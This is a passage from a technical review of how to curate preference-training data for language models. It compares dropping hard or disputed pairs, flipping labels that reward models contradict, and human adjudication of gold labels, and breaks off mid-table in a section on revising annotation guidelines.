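The researchers' examples suggest that high validation loss can reflect either a wrong label or a demanding task, so a curator who drops the hardest pairs loses both kinds. Near the point where performance began to fall, the labels were correct but the tasks required skills such as adding large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. Among the three pairs with the highest loss, at least two labels looked wrong. In one, a user asked for punctuation in a short phrase. The rejected response supplied it, while the chosen one added an unrequested description of the Alaskan coast. Three pairs from each level are too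 few to show how common such errors are.

Mistral did worse at math when trained without the demanding tasks. On GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems, it scored 30.4% after ordinary DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Gao and colleagues say the score fell because the discarded pairs included much of the mathematics, and because the model often gave correct answers in a conversational style that the automatic grader did not accept. Keeping 60% of the data instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%. The other three models lost much less or nothing at this filter size, with Llama-3-8B falling from 54.8% to 48.8%.

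### MixDPO: keeping close pairs for another kind of training

In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that close pairs harm DPO but argue that curators should not discard them. They measure a pair's difficulty by the margin between the ratings language models gave its two responses. When they trained Llama-3-8B on three sets of 5,000 pairs with different margins, the results got worse as the margin shrank.

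Their explanation is likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes both responses less likely. The DPO loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose training halves the probability of the chosen response and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth of what it was. The ratio of chosen to rejected grows fivefold, so the loss falls even though the model is now less likely to write the chosen response. The lost probability moves to other text that nobody has judged. Pang and colleagues suggest that close pairs are especially prone to this because small differences between similar responses give an unstable training signal.

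Their method, MixDPO, first trains on the pairs with larger margins using DPO. It then uses supervised fine-tuning for pairs with a margin below 0.5, which means training the model to reproduce the chosen response:

loss = −(1/T) Σ log π(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here y_t is the t-th token, or piece of text, in the chosen response, and T is the number of tokens. The rejected response is not in the formula, so the loss can fall only if the chosen response becomes more likely. In UltraFeedback, 7,387 pairs received this treatment.

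Pang and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge to compare the methods. In the table, the length-controlled win rate corrects for a judge's tendency to favor long answers. Arena-Hard uses harder prompts, and MT-Bench gives a score out of 10.

| Model | Method | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | DPO | 16.8% | 9.4% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
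| Llama-3-8B | Selective DPO | 30.4% | 8.9% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama-3-8B | MixDPO | 36.7% | 14.4% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral-7B | DPO | 4.7% | 5.1% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral-7B | Selective DPO | 5.5% | 3.9% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral-7B | MixDPO | 6.7% | 7.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO did best on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, but on Arena-Hard it did worse than ordinary DPO with Llama and no better than Selective DPO with Mistral. The table also gives weaker evidence for Selective DPO than first reported. With Llama, its large gain disappears once the win rate accounts for length, which suggests the model mostly learned to write longer answers. With Mistral, the gain is less than one point, well within the margin of error, compared with the 16 points Gao and colleagues reported. They found clear length-controlled gains for both models and acknowledged that their method favors longer responses.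 The two studies used different judges and training settings, so it is unclear which result would hold in other settings.

The most direct test of dropping compares two models that had identical DPO training on the easier pairs. One stopped there, while the other went on to supervised fine-tuning on the close pairs. The extra training clearly improved the length-controlled win rate and left the raw win rate roughly unchanged. It also seems to have protected other skills. Mistral scored 38.5% on GSM8K both before preference training and after MixDPO, but only 30.5% after DPO and 28.5% after Selective DPO.

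But MixDPO is sensitive to which pairs count as close. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 moved about half of the dataset into supervised fine-tuning and cut Llama's win rate from 36.7% to 2.6%, below the 10.2% it had before any preference training. When the researchers swapped the closest tenth of pairs with the next closest tenth, the win rate fell to 30.3%, about the same as Selective DPO's.

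There is also reason to doubt that likelihood displacement explains the results. Pang and colleagues tested four other methods designed to prevent it, including one that adds a supervised term to the DPO loss for every pair. With Llama, all four had lower win rates than ordinary DPO. If displacement were the main problem, at least some of them should have helped, though the methods may have needed better tuning.

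### Hard for a model or disputed by people

Neither study directly tests what happens when a curator drops pairs on which people disagree. Gao and colleagues measure difficulty by the loss of trained models, and Pang and colleagues by ratings from language models. The UltraFeedback labels also came from GPT-4. A pair about a long addition problem can be hard for a 7-billion-parameter model even though every human annotator would agree on the correct answer. People may also disagree about a pair that models learn easily. If the majority in a dataset consistently prefers longer answers, a model will quickly learn to predict that preference, and the pair will have a low loss even though some annotators disagreed.

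The two measures of difficulty may not select the same pairs. Pang and colleagues found that pairs with larger rating margins tended to have lower validation loss, but Gao and colleagues found that GPT-4's rating margins overlapped so much between easy and hard pairs that they considered the margins a poor guide to difficulty. When Pang and colleagues used a reward model's margin instead of the original ratings, MixDPO's length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 7.1%.

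People can prefer one response to another even when the rating margin is small. In HelpSteer2-Preference, annotators rated each response separately before comparing the two. Wang and colleagues found that annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness ratings. A curator who dropped all of these pairs as ties would lose many clear judgments.

Exact ties in model ratings may deserve more suspicion. Pang and colleagues trained models with DPO on 2,000 pairs whose two responses had identical scores, so the choice of winner was largely arbitrary. Llama's win rate fell from 10.2% to 6.3% when both responses were good and to 7.6% when both were poor. Mistral's rose from 1.2% to 2.4% and 1.9%, respectively.

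### What dropping costs

The most obvious drawback of dropping disputed pairs is losing data that someone has already paid for. HelpSteer2 collected about two annotations for every one it kept, and Selective DPO discards half of UltraFeedback. A less drastic option is to keep pairs with only a slight preference and give them less weight. Wang and colleagues multiplied the loss on each pair by 1, 2 or 3 according to the strength of the preference. This raised their reward model's RewardBench score from 91.5% to 92.7%, although the experiment covered only pairs that their filter had kept.

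Dropping disputed pairs also leaves the reward model without examples where judgments are close. During reinforcement learning, the language model often produces several similar answers to the same prompt, and the reward model must still rank them by extrapolating from what it learned on clear-cut pairs.

Dropping disputed pairs often leads to too much confidence. Suppose 60% of annotators prefer longer answers to a certain kind of question and 40% prefer shorter ones. Three annotators judge each pair, and the curator keeps only pairs on which all three chose the same response, as the HelpSteer rules do when there are three ratings. If the votes are independent, all three choose the longer answer with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 and the shorter one with probability 0.4³ = 0.064. The curator therefore keeps only 28% of the pairs, and 77% of those favor the longer answer, even though only 60%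 of annotators prefer it.

In general, this filter cubes the odds in favor of the majority's choice. The reward gap in the Bradley–Terry model is the logarithm of the odds, so it triples, from 0.41 to 1.22 in this example. Keeping every pair with its majority label also exaggerates the preference, but only to 65%, a gap of 0.61.

By the same arithmetic, dropping disputed pairs helps when one response is actually correct. If each annotator is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 89.6% of the time, but when all three agree, they are right 98.5% of the time. Keeping only unanimous pairs therefore removes almost all of the errors, though it also discards 48% of the pairs. In a dataset that mixes factual questions with matters of taste, the filter would remove errors from the factual questions but also distort the data on taste. A curator could avoid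 much of the distortion by dropping split votes only where there is an answer to check, such as in arithmetic or code, and keeping them where annotators disagree about length or tone.

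## Reversing labels that models reject

To flip a label, the curator must conclude that the annotator picked the worse response, which dropping the pair does not require. Flipping keeps the pair in the dataset, and a model can choose which labels to flip without new human work. The usual signal is a negative reward gap, meaning that the rejected response scores higher than the chosen one.

### Preference strength by model vote

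Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, applied this idea to HH-RLHF. (They are a different team from the NVIDIA researchers behind HelpSteer2.) They trained ten reward models on the same pairs, each time in a different random order, and averaged the ten reward gaps for each pair:

preference strength = (1/10) Σ [r_m(chosen) − r_m(rejected)]

Here r_m is the score from model m. In one pair, a user asks how to study for a test. The annotator chose the reply "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice, and the pair has a strength of −5.86. A pair of nearly identical questions about a running routine has a strength of 0.003. In a third pair, the annotator chose a refusal to give out a singer's home address over a reply that supplies one, and the strength is 9.16.

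About 25% of the training pairs had a negative strength, even though the models had trained on those labels. This share depends heavily on the method, so it isn't an estimate of the error rate. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) reports that Cleanlab, a tool for finding label errors, flagged 39% of HH-RLHF.

Wang and colleagues then sorted the pairs by strength, split them into ten equal groups and trained a new reward model on each group. The models trained on the two lowest groups did worse than chance on held-out pairs. The models trained on the next two groups were right about half the time, and those trained on the other six did much better. When the researchers flipped the labels in the lowest fifth, models trained on those pairs did about as well as models trained on ordinary pairs.

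The same result could occur in a dataset with no wrong labels. Suppose 75% of annotators prefer long answers, 25% prefer short ones, and one annotator labels each pair. The reward models learn to favor length, so the pairs in which the annotator chose the short answer get a negative strength. A model trained only on those pairs learns to favor short answers and matches 25% of held-out labels. If the labels are flipped before training, it matches 75%. The experiment therefore shows that the labels in the lowest fifth contradict the main pattern in the data, but it doesn't show that the main pattern is right.

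### When flipping pays

Flipping a group of labels turns an error rate of q into 1 − q, so it helps only if more than half of them are wrong.

Wang and colleagues provide numbers to test this. They had GPT-4 label the held-out pairs, sorted the pairs by preference strength, and measured how often GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label in each group of 500. In the table, GPT-4 is treated as correct for illustration.

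| Preference strength | GPT-4 agrees with the label | Errors if kept | Errors if flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 500 pairs | 16.4% | 83.6% (418 pairs) | 16.4% (82 pairs) |
| 500 pairs near zero | 54.4% | 45.6% (228 pairs) | 54.4% (272 pairs) |
| Highest 500 pairs | 95.6% | 4.4% (22 pairs) | 95.6% (478 pairs) |

Flipping removes most of the errors in the lowest group but adds 44 errors in the group near zero. A slightly negative gap is therefore a poor reason to flip a label. When Wang and colleagues trained on the full dataset, they flipped only the lowest 10% of pairs, although 25% had a negative strength.

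Flipping every label that a model contradicts leaves the dataset with the model's labels and therefore the model's error rate. If the annotators are right on 80% of pairs and the model on 75%, errors rise from 20% to 25%. A model that is less accurate than the annotators overall can still help, but only if the curator limits flipping to pairs where the model is much more reliable than the label.

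Any such rule will miss some wrong labels. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) proves, for a simplified statistical model, that one annotation per pair is enough to identify reversed labels only when the two responses differ by a large enough margin. When the responses are close, wrong labels are hard to distinguish from correct ones.

Even random errors are hard to find. *PLC-DPO* (2026) reversed 20% of the labels in a dataset and used a method to estimate the probability that each label was wrong. The estimates averaged 0.473 for the reversed labels and 0.197 for the untouched ones. For a randomly chosen reversed label and a randomly chosen untouched one, the reversed label would get the higher estimate about 73% of the time. The estimates are useful for adjusting the training loss, which is a milder remedy and a form of discounting. They are weak support for reversing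 labels, because a rule that reversed only those with an estimate above 0.5 would probably miss many of the planted errors.

### Flipping compared with removing the same pairs

Flipping labels did improve the language models that Wang and colleagues trained. *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), a conference version of the work, used GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model trained with flipped labels to one trained with the original labels. On 100 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, the flipped-label model won 66 comparisons and lost 10. On 100 ordinary requests for help, each model won 20 and the rest were ties. In summarizing Reddit posts, the flipped-label model won 53 to 42, a difference that could easily be chance.

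The study did not test whether removing the same pairs would have worked as well. Yeh and Li (2025) made that comparison on four datasets in *Clean First, Align Later*. They flagged pairs in several ways, removed or flipped them, trained Llama-3-8B on the resulting data with DPO, and scored its answers with a separate reward model. The table shows the average score for two of the flagging methods. One uses the mean reward gap, following Wang and colleagues, but with eight models instead of ten. The other flags a pair if more than half of six publicly available reward models contradict its label.

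| Dataset | No cleaning | Reward gap: removed | Reward gap: flipped | Majority of six: removed | Majority of six: flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.001 | 6.333 | 5.248 | 7.287 | 7.010 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 3.889 | 4.114 | 4.253 | 4.028 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 6.482 | 6.125 | 8.478 | 3.179 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 6.534 | 5.207 | 6.834 | 5.458 |

Yeh and Li compared removing flagged pairs with flipping their labels, using five ways of flagging pairs on each of four datasets. Removing scored higher in 16 of the 20 comparisons. Flipping beat no cleaning in only three, once by 0.005 points. When flagging pairs by reward gap, they tried thresholds from 10% to 40% of the data and reported the best, so a badly chosen threshold probably doesn't explain the poor results. But the scores come from a reward model, which may share the preferences of the models that flagged the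 pairs.

To find out why flipping did badly, Yeh and Li read 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the six models had flagged. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting, a vague question or a request to describe products without any information about them. Both responses to these prompts were usually generic or made up, so reversing the label could not make the pair a good example. Other flagged pairs had correct labels, which flipping made wrong.

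This changes the condition for flipping. Suppose that among the flagged pairs, w have a wrong label, r have a right one, and u have two responses so poor that training on either does harm. Count a right label as +1, a wrong one as −1 and a pair of poor responses as −h. The three policies are then worth:

- keeping: r − w − hu
- removing: 0
- flipping: w − r − hu

Flipping beats keeping if w is larger than r, as before, but it beats removing only if w − r is larger than hu. Suppose 100 flagged pairs include 45 with wrong labels, 25 with right labels and 30 with two poor responses. Flipping them is worth 20 − 30h relative to removing them, so removing is better if h is above two thirds. Removing disputed pairs can therefore be better than flipping them even when more of the labels are wrong than right.

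Wang and colleagues' results on harmful prompts remain hard to reconcile with the drop in performance that Yeh and Li found on HH-RLHF. The two teams used different base models, training methods and judges, any of which could explain the discrepancy. Gao and colleagues also saw little or no benefit when they tried flipping the hard pairs in Selective DPO.

### Skywork-Reward-V2

The AI company Skywork obtained much better results from flipping by spending months on human review first. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Language models had written prompts or responses in over 99% of them. The first stage of their procedure covered fewer than a million pairs and ran for eight rounds:

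1. Human reviewers check some of the pairs, using a guideline that a language model wrote for each one. They must look up factual claims with a search engine and have a language model run any code. Their decisions become gold labels, and they discard pairs they cannot decide.
2. The researchers train a reward model on pairs labeled by judge models and test it against the gold labels.
3. For each gold pair that the reward model gets wrong, they retrieve up to eight similar pairs that nobody has reviewed. They retrieve fewer for pairs it gets right, depending on its confidence.
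4. Several judge models label the new pairs and combine their votes. For each pair, the judges see similar examples with human labels.

In the second stage, Liu and colleagues used no human reviewers and applied two consistency checks to the remaining tens of millions of pairs. The best reward model from the first stage scored each pair, and if it contradicted the original label, the guided judge models decided the pair. The researchers also trained a gold reward model on human-verified pairs alone. A pair passed if its original label agreed with the gold reward model and with either the judges or the best reward model.

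This left 26 million pairs and 14 million discarded ones. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. Adding discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the average to 88.6. Liu and colleagues describe the added pairs as those whose reversed labels agree with humans, so they may not have used all 14 million.

The score rose on every benchmark. The largest gain, from 83.4 to 87.2, was on a test built from problems with checkable answers. The larger volume of data is unlikely to explain the improvement by itself, because adding 12 million pairs with their original labels in an earlier version of the project brought almost no gain.

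### Why human labels made the difference

Liu and colleagues also ran their first stage without human guidance, using a reward model and judge models to select which pairs to dispute. In each round, they compared a reward model trained on the remaining pairs with one trained on those pairs plus the disputed pairs with their labels flipped.

| Round | With human guidance: removed | With human guidance: flipped | Without: removed | Without: flipped |
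|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 71.0 | 73.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 79.0 | 72.2 | 72.0 |
| 8 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 74.2 | 74.5 |

With human guidance, flipping labels beat removing pairs in every measurement, by 2.0 to 5.2 points. Without it, flipping did worse than removing in seven of the nine measurements. This fits the break-even condition and helps explain why Yeh and Li, who had no human check on their flags, usually got better results by removing pairs.

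A check on samples from the second stage supports the same conclusion. Humans agreed with 92% of the reversals when the gold reward model and the best first-stage model selected the labels to flip, but with only 57% to 61% when two older reward models selected them, alone or together. If the humans were right, flipping cuts the error rate among the selected pairs from 92% to 8% with the first two models, but only from 57% to 43% in the worst case with the older ones. Even at 92% agreement, flipping 14 million pairs would create about 1.1 million wrong labels.

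Liu and colleagues tested a single round to measure what each part of the first stage contributes. The tests concern selecting good pairs, not flipping labels, but they show where reliable judgments come from. Filtering new pairs with unguided judge models improved the starting reward model by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human curation improved it by 2.3 points. Showing the judge models similar human-labeled examples added 0.9 points over unguided judging.

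Human review helped much more when the reviewers had support:

| What the reviewers had | Average score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No review (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for the pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and the full set of rules | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The same people reviewed a different set of pairs in each condition. Before review, models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 could be chance, but the gain of 3.2 almost certainly isn't. A second human opinion helped little on its own. Most of the benefit came from giving reviewers a standard to apply and a way to check facts.

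Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the authors, provided this support over roughly nine months, at an estimated 10 to 70 cents per pair. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not rigorously verify the flipped pool. They also trained language models only with reward models that had not seen the flipped pairs, so the 2.8-point gain applies to reward model benchmarks, and its effect on a finished assistant is unknown.

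### Correcting errors or overruling dissent

A reward model trained on majority opinion will tend to reject labels from annotators who disagree with the majority, as in the example of long and short answers. Adding more models does not help if they all learn from the same labels. Wang and colleagues' ten models differed in the order of their training data, so their vote reduces the effect of chance in training but not of a preference that all ten learned. If a benchmark's labels reflect the same preference, flipping the dissenting labels will raise the score whether or not those labels were wrong.

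One of Wang and colleagues' findings partly supports this objection. They tested their reward models on held-out pairs, using both the original labels and labels from GPT-4. On the original labels, the model trained without flipping reached a higher peak accuracy than the models trained with flipping, but on GPT-4's labels it did not. They conclude that it was fitting noise. However, learning random mistakes in the training pairs does not help a model predict random mistakes in the held-out pairs. Unless the higher peak was chance, the model must have learned a pattern in the annotators' choices that is absent from GPT-4's. This could be a bad habit, such as trusting a confident tone, or a legitimate preference, and flipping would weaken either one. The same model's accuracy later fell on both sets of labels, which does look like ordinary overfitting.

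Agreement with another model is not an independent check either, because both models may have learned the same majority taste. *PLC-DPO* reports that its estimates were higher for labels that a separate reward model also contradicted, as it did for 22.9% of unaltered UltraFeedback pairs. The method also makes almost no corrections early in training, which makes the model less likely to reinforce its own early mistakes, but this does not help if both models share the same taste.

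The objection is much weaker where an answer can be checked. Skywork's largest gain came on problems with known solutions, where a higher score means the reward model more often picks the correct answer. Liu and colleagues' judge models classified about three quarters of the pairs as objective, so much of the flipping may have corrected real mistakes.

Liu and colleagues' evidence is less convincing on matters of taste. The flipped pairs also raised the score on a benchmark of real users' choices from 77.3 to 79.8, but a model can improve on pooled choices by siding with the majority more often. The 92% human agreement has a similar weakness, because it combines objective and subjective pairs. On a separate set of gold pairs, the guided judge models matched the human labels on 93% of objective pairs and 84% of subjective ones. Reviewers also preferred working on objective pairs with little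 controversy, and Liu and colleagues say their protocol may not fully capture minority preferences.

Two tests would help to answer the objection. A curator could report the effect of flipping separately for pairs with a checkable answer and pairs that depend on taste. If the gains came only from the first kind, the curator would have no reason to flip the second. The curator could also ask the original annotators to label a sample of the flipped pairs again, without showing them the model's label, and see whether they make the same choices.

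Researchers could also plant two kinds of disagreement in a dataset by reversing some labels at random and having a minority of simulated annotators consistently prefer, say, shorter answers. A method that finds errors should flip many of the randomly reversed labels but few of the minority's. *PLC-DPO* planted only random reversals, so its results show that the method can detect some errors but not that it would leave consistent dissent alone. Finally, researchers should test a reward model trained on flipped labels against held-out judgments from the people whose labels were flipped, and score these separately from everyone else's. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues report such a test.

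## Human adjudication and disputed gold labels

A curator can ask people to settle a disputed label instead of letting a model overrule it. Adjudicators can look up facts, weigh the reasons behind each label and decide that every original answer was wrong. This is slower and more expensive than dropping the item or flipping its label, so it best suits gold labels. It helps only if the adjudicators' answer is better than the original label.

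### Who decides, and on which items

The cheapest option is to have the original annotators discuss their disagreements. For *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of advice from language models, two raters scored all 4,134 responses. If their scores on any dimension differed by at least 2 points, they reread the scenario description, exchanged written justifications and agreed on a final score, which could be one that neither had given. In *Analyzing LLM Reasoning to Uncover Mental Health Stigma* (2026), two clinicians discussed passages whose severity they had rated differently. In the few cases where they still disagreed, the researchers kept both ratings and used the average.

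A senior person can also settle disputes. Twelve annotators voted on the labels in *Swiss4Arg* (2026), a dataset of arguments in the Swiss national languages, and a designated adjudicator decided the 107 ties, about 2% of the labels. The researchers released the original votes with the final labels so others can study the disagreement. For *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a senior haematologist reviewed questions about patient records when two annotators disagreed or only one had answered. The haematologist could adopt either answer or write a new one, and also classified each dispute. One class was for disputes in which neither answer was an error because both were correct and differed only in detail.

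A third option is to have a panel review disputed items. For *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), three annotators, including a senior reviewer, voted on these items or discussed them. The researchers removed items whose ambiguity the panel could not resolve, to keep hard cases from "artificially lowering" the agreement figures. Like NVIDIA's filters, removing these items raises the figures even if annotators agree no better than before.

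The amount of work depends mainly on what triggers a review. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of multi-step reasoning, an extra annotator reviewed every response where the first two disagreed on any label. This came to 823 of 2,598 responses (31.7%), compared with about 2% for the ties in *Swiss4Arg*.

### A worked procedure: SafeTutors

Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues (2026), in *SAFETUTORS*, combined several of these methods to check a benchmark for AI tutors. Each item is a student's message or dialogue designed to tempt the tutor into a particular failing, such as giving away the answer. The procedure has five steps:

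1. Annotators study the guidelines and three worked examples for each of 11 risk categories, one clearly safe, one clearly unsafe and one borderline. They label a pilot set, discuss their disagreements and must match at least 80% of its gold labels to continue.
2. Two undergraduates check whether each item is scientifically sound and realistic. They discuss any disagreement, and a senior researcher in learning sciences decides if they can't settle it.
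3. Doctoral students with teaching experience check whether the item fits its assigned risk category. A second student checks 30% of the items, and the senior researcher again decides where discussion fails.
4. Three crowd workers judge whether an item fits its category, answering "aligned", "not aligned" or "unsure". The majority answer wins. If all three answers differ, the senior researcher decides, which happened for 152 of 3,600 items (4.2%).
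5. The senior researcher reviews items that passed the check in step 2 but failed the one in step 3. There were 57 of these among 1,500 items. The team removed 21 that missed their intended risk and kept 36 that fitted more than one category, with a flag to mark the ambiguity.

The 4.2% is much lower than the share of items on which the crowd workers disagreed, because the senior researcher sees only items on which all three workers gave different answers. With three possible answers, that can happen only if one worker is unsure. The majority decides two-to-one votes. In one example, a student asks the tutor to check their reasoning. Two workers thought this did not fit the assigned category and one thought it did, so the item was labeled "not aligned" without further review. To find out whether such majorities are right, a curator would have to send a sample of them to the adjudicator as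 well.

### Whether adjudicators agree with one another

Most projects adjudicate each item only once, so they can't measure whether a second adjudicator would have made the same decision. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) had two adjudicators review some of the same items. The researchers collected 541 chatbot responses to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases and split each response into short sections. The main analysis covers 1,741 sections that all annotators agreed contained a factual claim.

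The first-pass annotators were medical professionals, students in medical training and AI researchers. In 402 sections (23%), they disagreed about whether there was an error. They agreed that there was an error in only six sections.

Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 look for errors and built a pool of 834 sections for adjudication. The pool contained the 402 disputed sections, 389 in which only GPT-5 had found an error, and 43 others, most of which contained a planted error that everyone had missed. General practitioners, recruited online at $130 an hour, reviewed every section. Professional fact checkers reviewed the same sections separately and had to find published evidence. Both groups judged each section, read the comments from the annotators and GPT-5, and then gave a final answer.

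The experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections and the fact checkers in 596. The table shows how often two people from the same group agreed. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Group | Comparisons | Both found an error | Both found none | Disagreed | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass annotators | 13,217 | 2% | 82% | 16% | 0.15 |
| Medical experts | 114 | 79% | 2% | 19% | 0.05 |
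| Fact checkers | 203 | 58% | 9% | 33% | about 0.15 |

Two experts agreed on 81% of sections, but alpha is close to 0 because each found an error in nearly every section. One expert found an error in 89% of the sections where the other did, and in 85% of those where the other did not. The 95% confidence interval for alpha is wide, from −0.12 to 0.27. These results cover only sections that had already been flagged, and experts might agree more on a random sample.

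The two groups of adjudicators, experts and fact checkers, did not agree closely with each other either. They gave the same answer in 73% of cases, a score of 0.18 on a version of kappa for comparing groups. GPT-5 agreed more closely with the fact checkers (0.40) than the experts did. Cecil and Freedman advise treating the adjudicators' judgments as another perspective on the data, not as the final truth.

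Adjudication was still useful for finding errors that the first annotators had missed. A single first-pass annotator found only 21% of the errors, judged by the experts' decisions. By the same standard, GPT-5 found 71%, and 90% of the sections it flagged contained an error. Only 2% of its flags were correct when measured against the labels on which all first-pass annotators agreed, so a developer with only those labels would have concluded that GPT-5 was useless. The 71% and 90% are somewhat inflated because GPT-5 helped choose which sections the experts saw. In new runs whose flags nobody had reviewed, it found 67% of the errors, and 82% of its flags were correct.

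The first annotators' overall ratings were an even worse guide to accuracy. When a response had one or two sections and every section contained an error, they most often rated the whole response fully accurate. This matters for preference pairs because annotators usually compare whole responses.

The researchers also had medical experts review 124 sections of an existing dataset, MedExpert, where GPT-5 disagreed with the recorded label. The experts found errors in 51 of the 65 sections that only GPT-5 had flagged, and no errors in 27 of the 59 that only the original annotators had flagged. However, the experts used a broader definition of error than MedExpert's creators, and some of the new errors were trivial, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during a prenatal test. Others, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after that test, could cause harm.

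### Disputes that evidence can settle

An adjudicator can look up the number of electors in a US presidential election, but not whether a 356-word answer about necklaces is better than a 53-word one. If the adjudicator chooses the shorter answer, the gold label records the adjudicator's taste, and people who use the dataset may mistake it for a fact.

Experts can disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists with similar training rated 360 language model responses to mental health questions, using the same calibrated rubric to score eight aspects of each response. Their intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of variation in the ratings that comes from differences between the responses, was between 0.09 and 0.30, below the 0.40 that researchers typically consider the minimum. The disagreement was systematic, and each psychiatrist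 could explain it with a coherent clinical philosophy.

If a curator made any one of these psychiatrists the senior adjudicator, the labels would become consistent, but a model trained on them would learn that person's approach. Averaging the ratings would still impose a choice, though a less visible one, because the average might not match any of the three approaches.

Many disputes involve both facts and standards. In the medical study, whether a cited publication exists is a question of fact, but whether a fake citation makes a section inaccurate depends on the guidelines. Under the first-pass guidelines, annotators did not have to check references, while the medical experts were told that a nonexistent publication could count as a minor error. So some of the errors the first annotators seemed to miss were outside their task.

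A curator can separate the two by asking adjudicators what evidence supports their decision and whether the person they overruled would accept it. If there is evidence that person would accept, the curator can correct the label. If not, the curator should keep the original votes, or at least record whose standard the final label follows. Search engines made Skywork's reviewers more useful, but they help only with factual disputes.

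### Rechecking benchmarks that models dispute

Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, rechecked gold labels in two benchmarks of news summaries, QAGS-C and SummEval. Each label marks whether a summary contains a hallucination, which is information the article does not support. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, gave a reason and quoted the unsupported words. Two adjudicators then reviewed cases where the gold label and the two models did not all agree. They reviewed all 41 of these cases in QAGS-C, which has 235 summaries, but only 100 of the 242 cases in SummEval, which has 1,600 summaries.

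| | QAGS-C before | QAGS-C after | SummEval before | SummEval after (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold label and both models agree | 82.6% | 88.9% | 84.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5 Mini accuracy | 86.0% | 90.2% | 88.7% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash accuracy | 87.7% | 96.2% | 86.9% | 90.7% |

When both models rejected the gold label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 cases in QAGS-C and 55 of 63 in SummEval. When only Gemini rejected it, they agreed with Gemini in about three quarters of cases. When only GPT-5 Mini did, they agreed with it in 4 of 22. The new labels therefore changed the comparison between the models as well as their scores. On QAGS-C, Gemini's lead grew from 1.7 to 6 points.

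The last column can't be entirely right. If the gold label and both models agree on 92.4% of summaries, each model's accuracy must be at least 92.4%, yet both reported accuracies are lower. Applying the adjudicators' decisions on the 100 reviewed cases to the rest of SummEval gives about 95% for GPT-5 Mini and 97% for Gemini. That would put Gemini ahead on this benchmark too, though the estimate assumes the 142 unreviewed cases resemble the reviewed ones.

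The adjudication method also favored the models. Adjudicators saw each model's reason and the words it flagged, but only the label from the original annotators. Atasoy and colleagues acknowledge that this can influence decisions, and the medical study gives an idea of how much. In 8% of the experts' judgments in that study, an expert who had seen no error changed their answer after reading the comments. Some of those comments pointed out real mistakes, but Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive comment can also be wrong.

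The adjudicators were two of the study's authors, both from computer science, and they used their own definitions of hallucination. They initially agreed on 88% of the QAGS-C cases and 83% of the SummEval cases. If discussion did not settle a case, the final label was the majority among the gold label, the two models' labels and the two adjudicators' labels. Because the adjudicators were split on these cases, the final label matched the models' whenever both models' labels differed from the gold label.

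Finally, the adjudicators did not review summaries on which the models agreed with the gold label, so any mistakes the models and the label shared remain. A fairer test would include a random sample of those summaries. It would also hide the models' answers until the adjudicators had made a first decision, or show them an equally detailed argument for the gold label.

### Revising the guidelines

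Settling disputed items one at a time does not prevent the same dispute over similar items. If annotators disagree because a rule is vague, experts can rewrite the rule and have the affected items labeled again. The clinicians who rated stigma did part of this when they updated their rubric after discussing cases it did not cover.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreements between models to decide which rules needed work. Two education experts had spent six months writing guidelines for labeling what math tutors do in each turn of a conversation, with 30 possible labels. The researchers took the earliest version of the guidelines and had six models from different companies apply it to 6,595 new utterances. They measured disagreement on each utterance as

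D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

where p_c is the share of models that chose label c and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if all six differ. If three choose one label and three another, D is 0.39.

The researchers then compared three ways of using the experts' time. In each case, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the revisions:

- The experts reviewed and edited changes that the model had proposed after studying the disagreements.
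- The experts answered general questions that the model had written about the disagreements, such as how to tell two similar labels apart.
- The experts labeled 120 disputed utterances and explained each choice, without seeing the models' answers. The model turned the explanations into rules.

To test each version of the guidelines, the six models used it to label 4,032 other utterances on which the experts had already agreed.

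| Guidelines | Accuracy | Time per expert for the revision |
|---|---|---|
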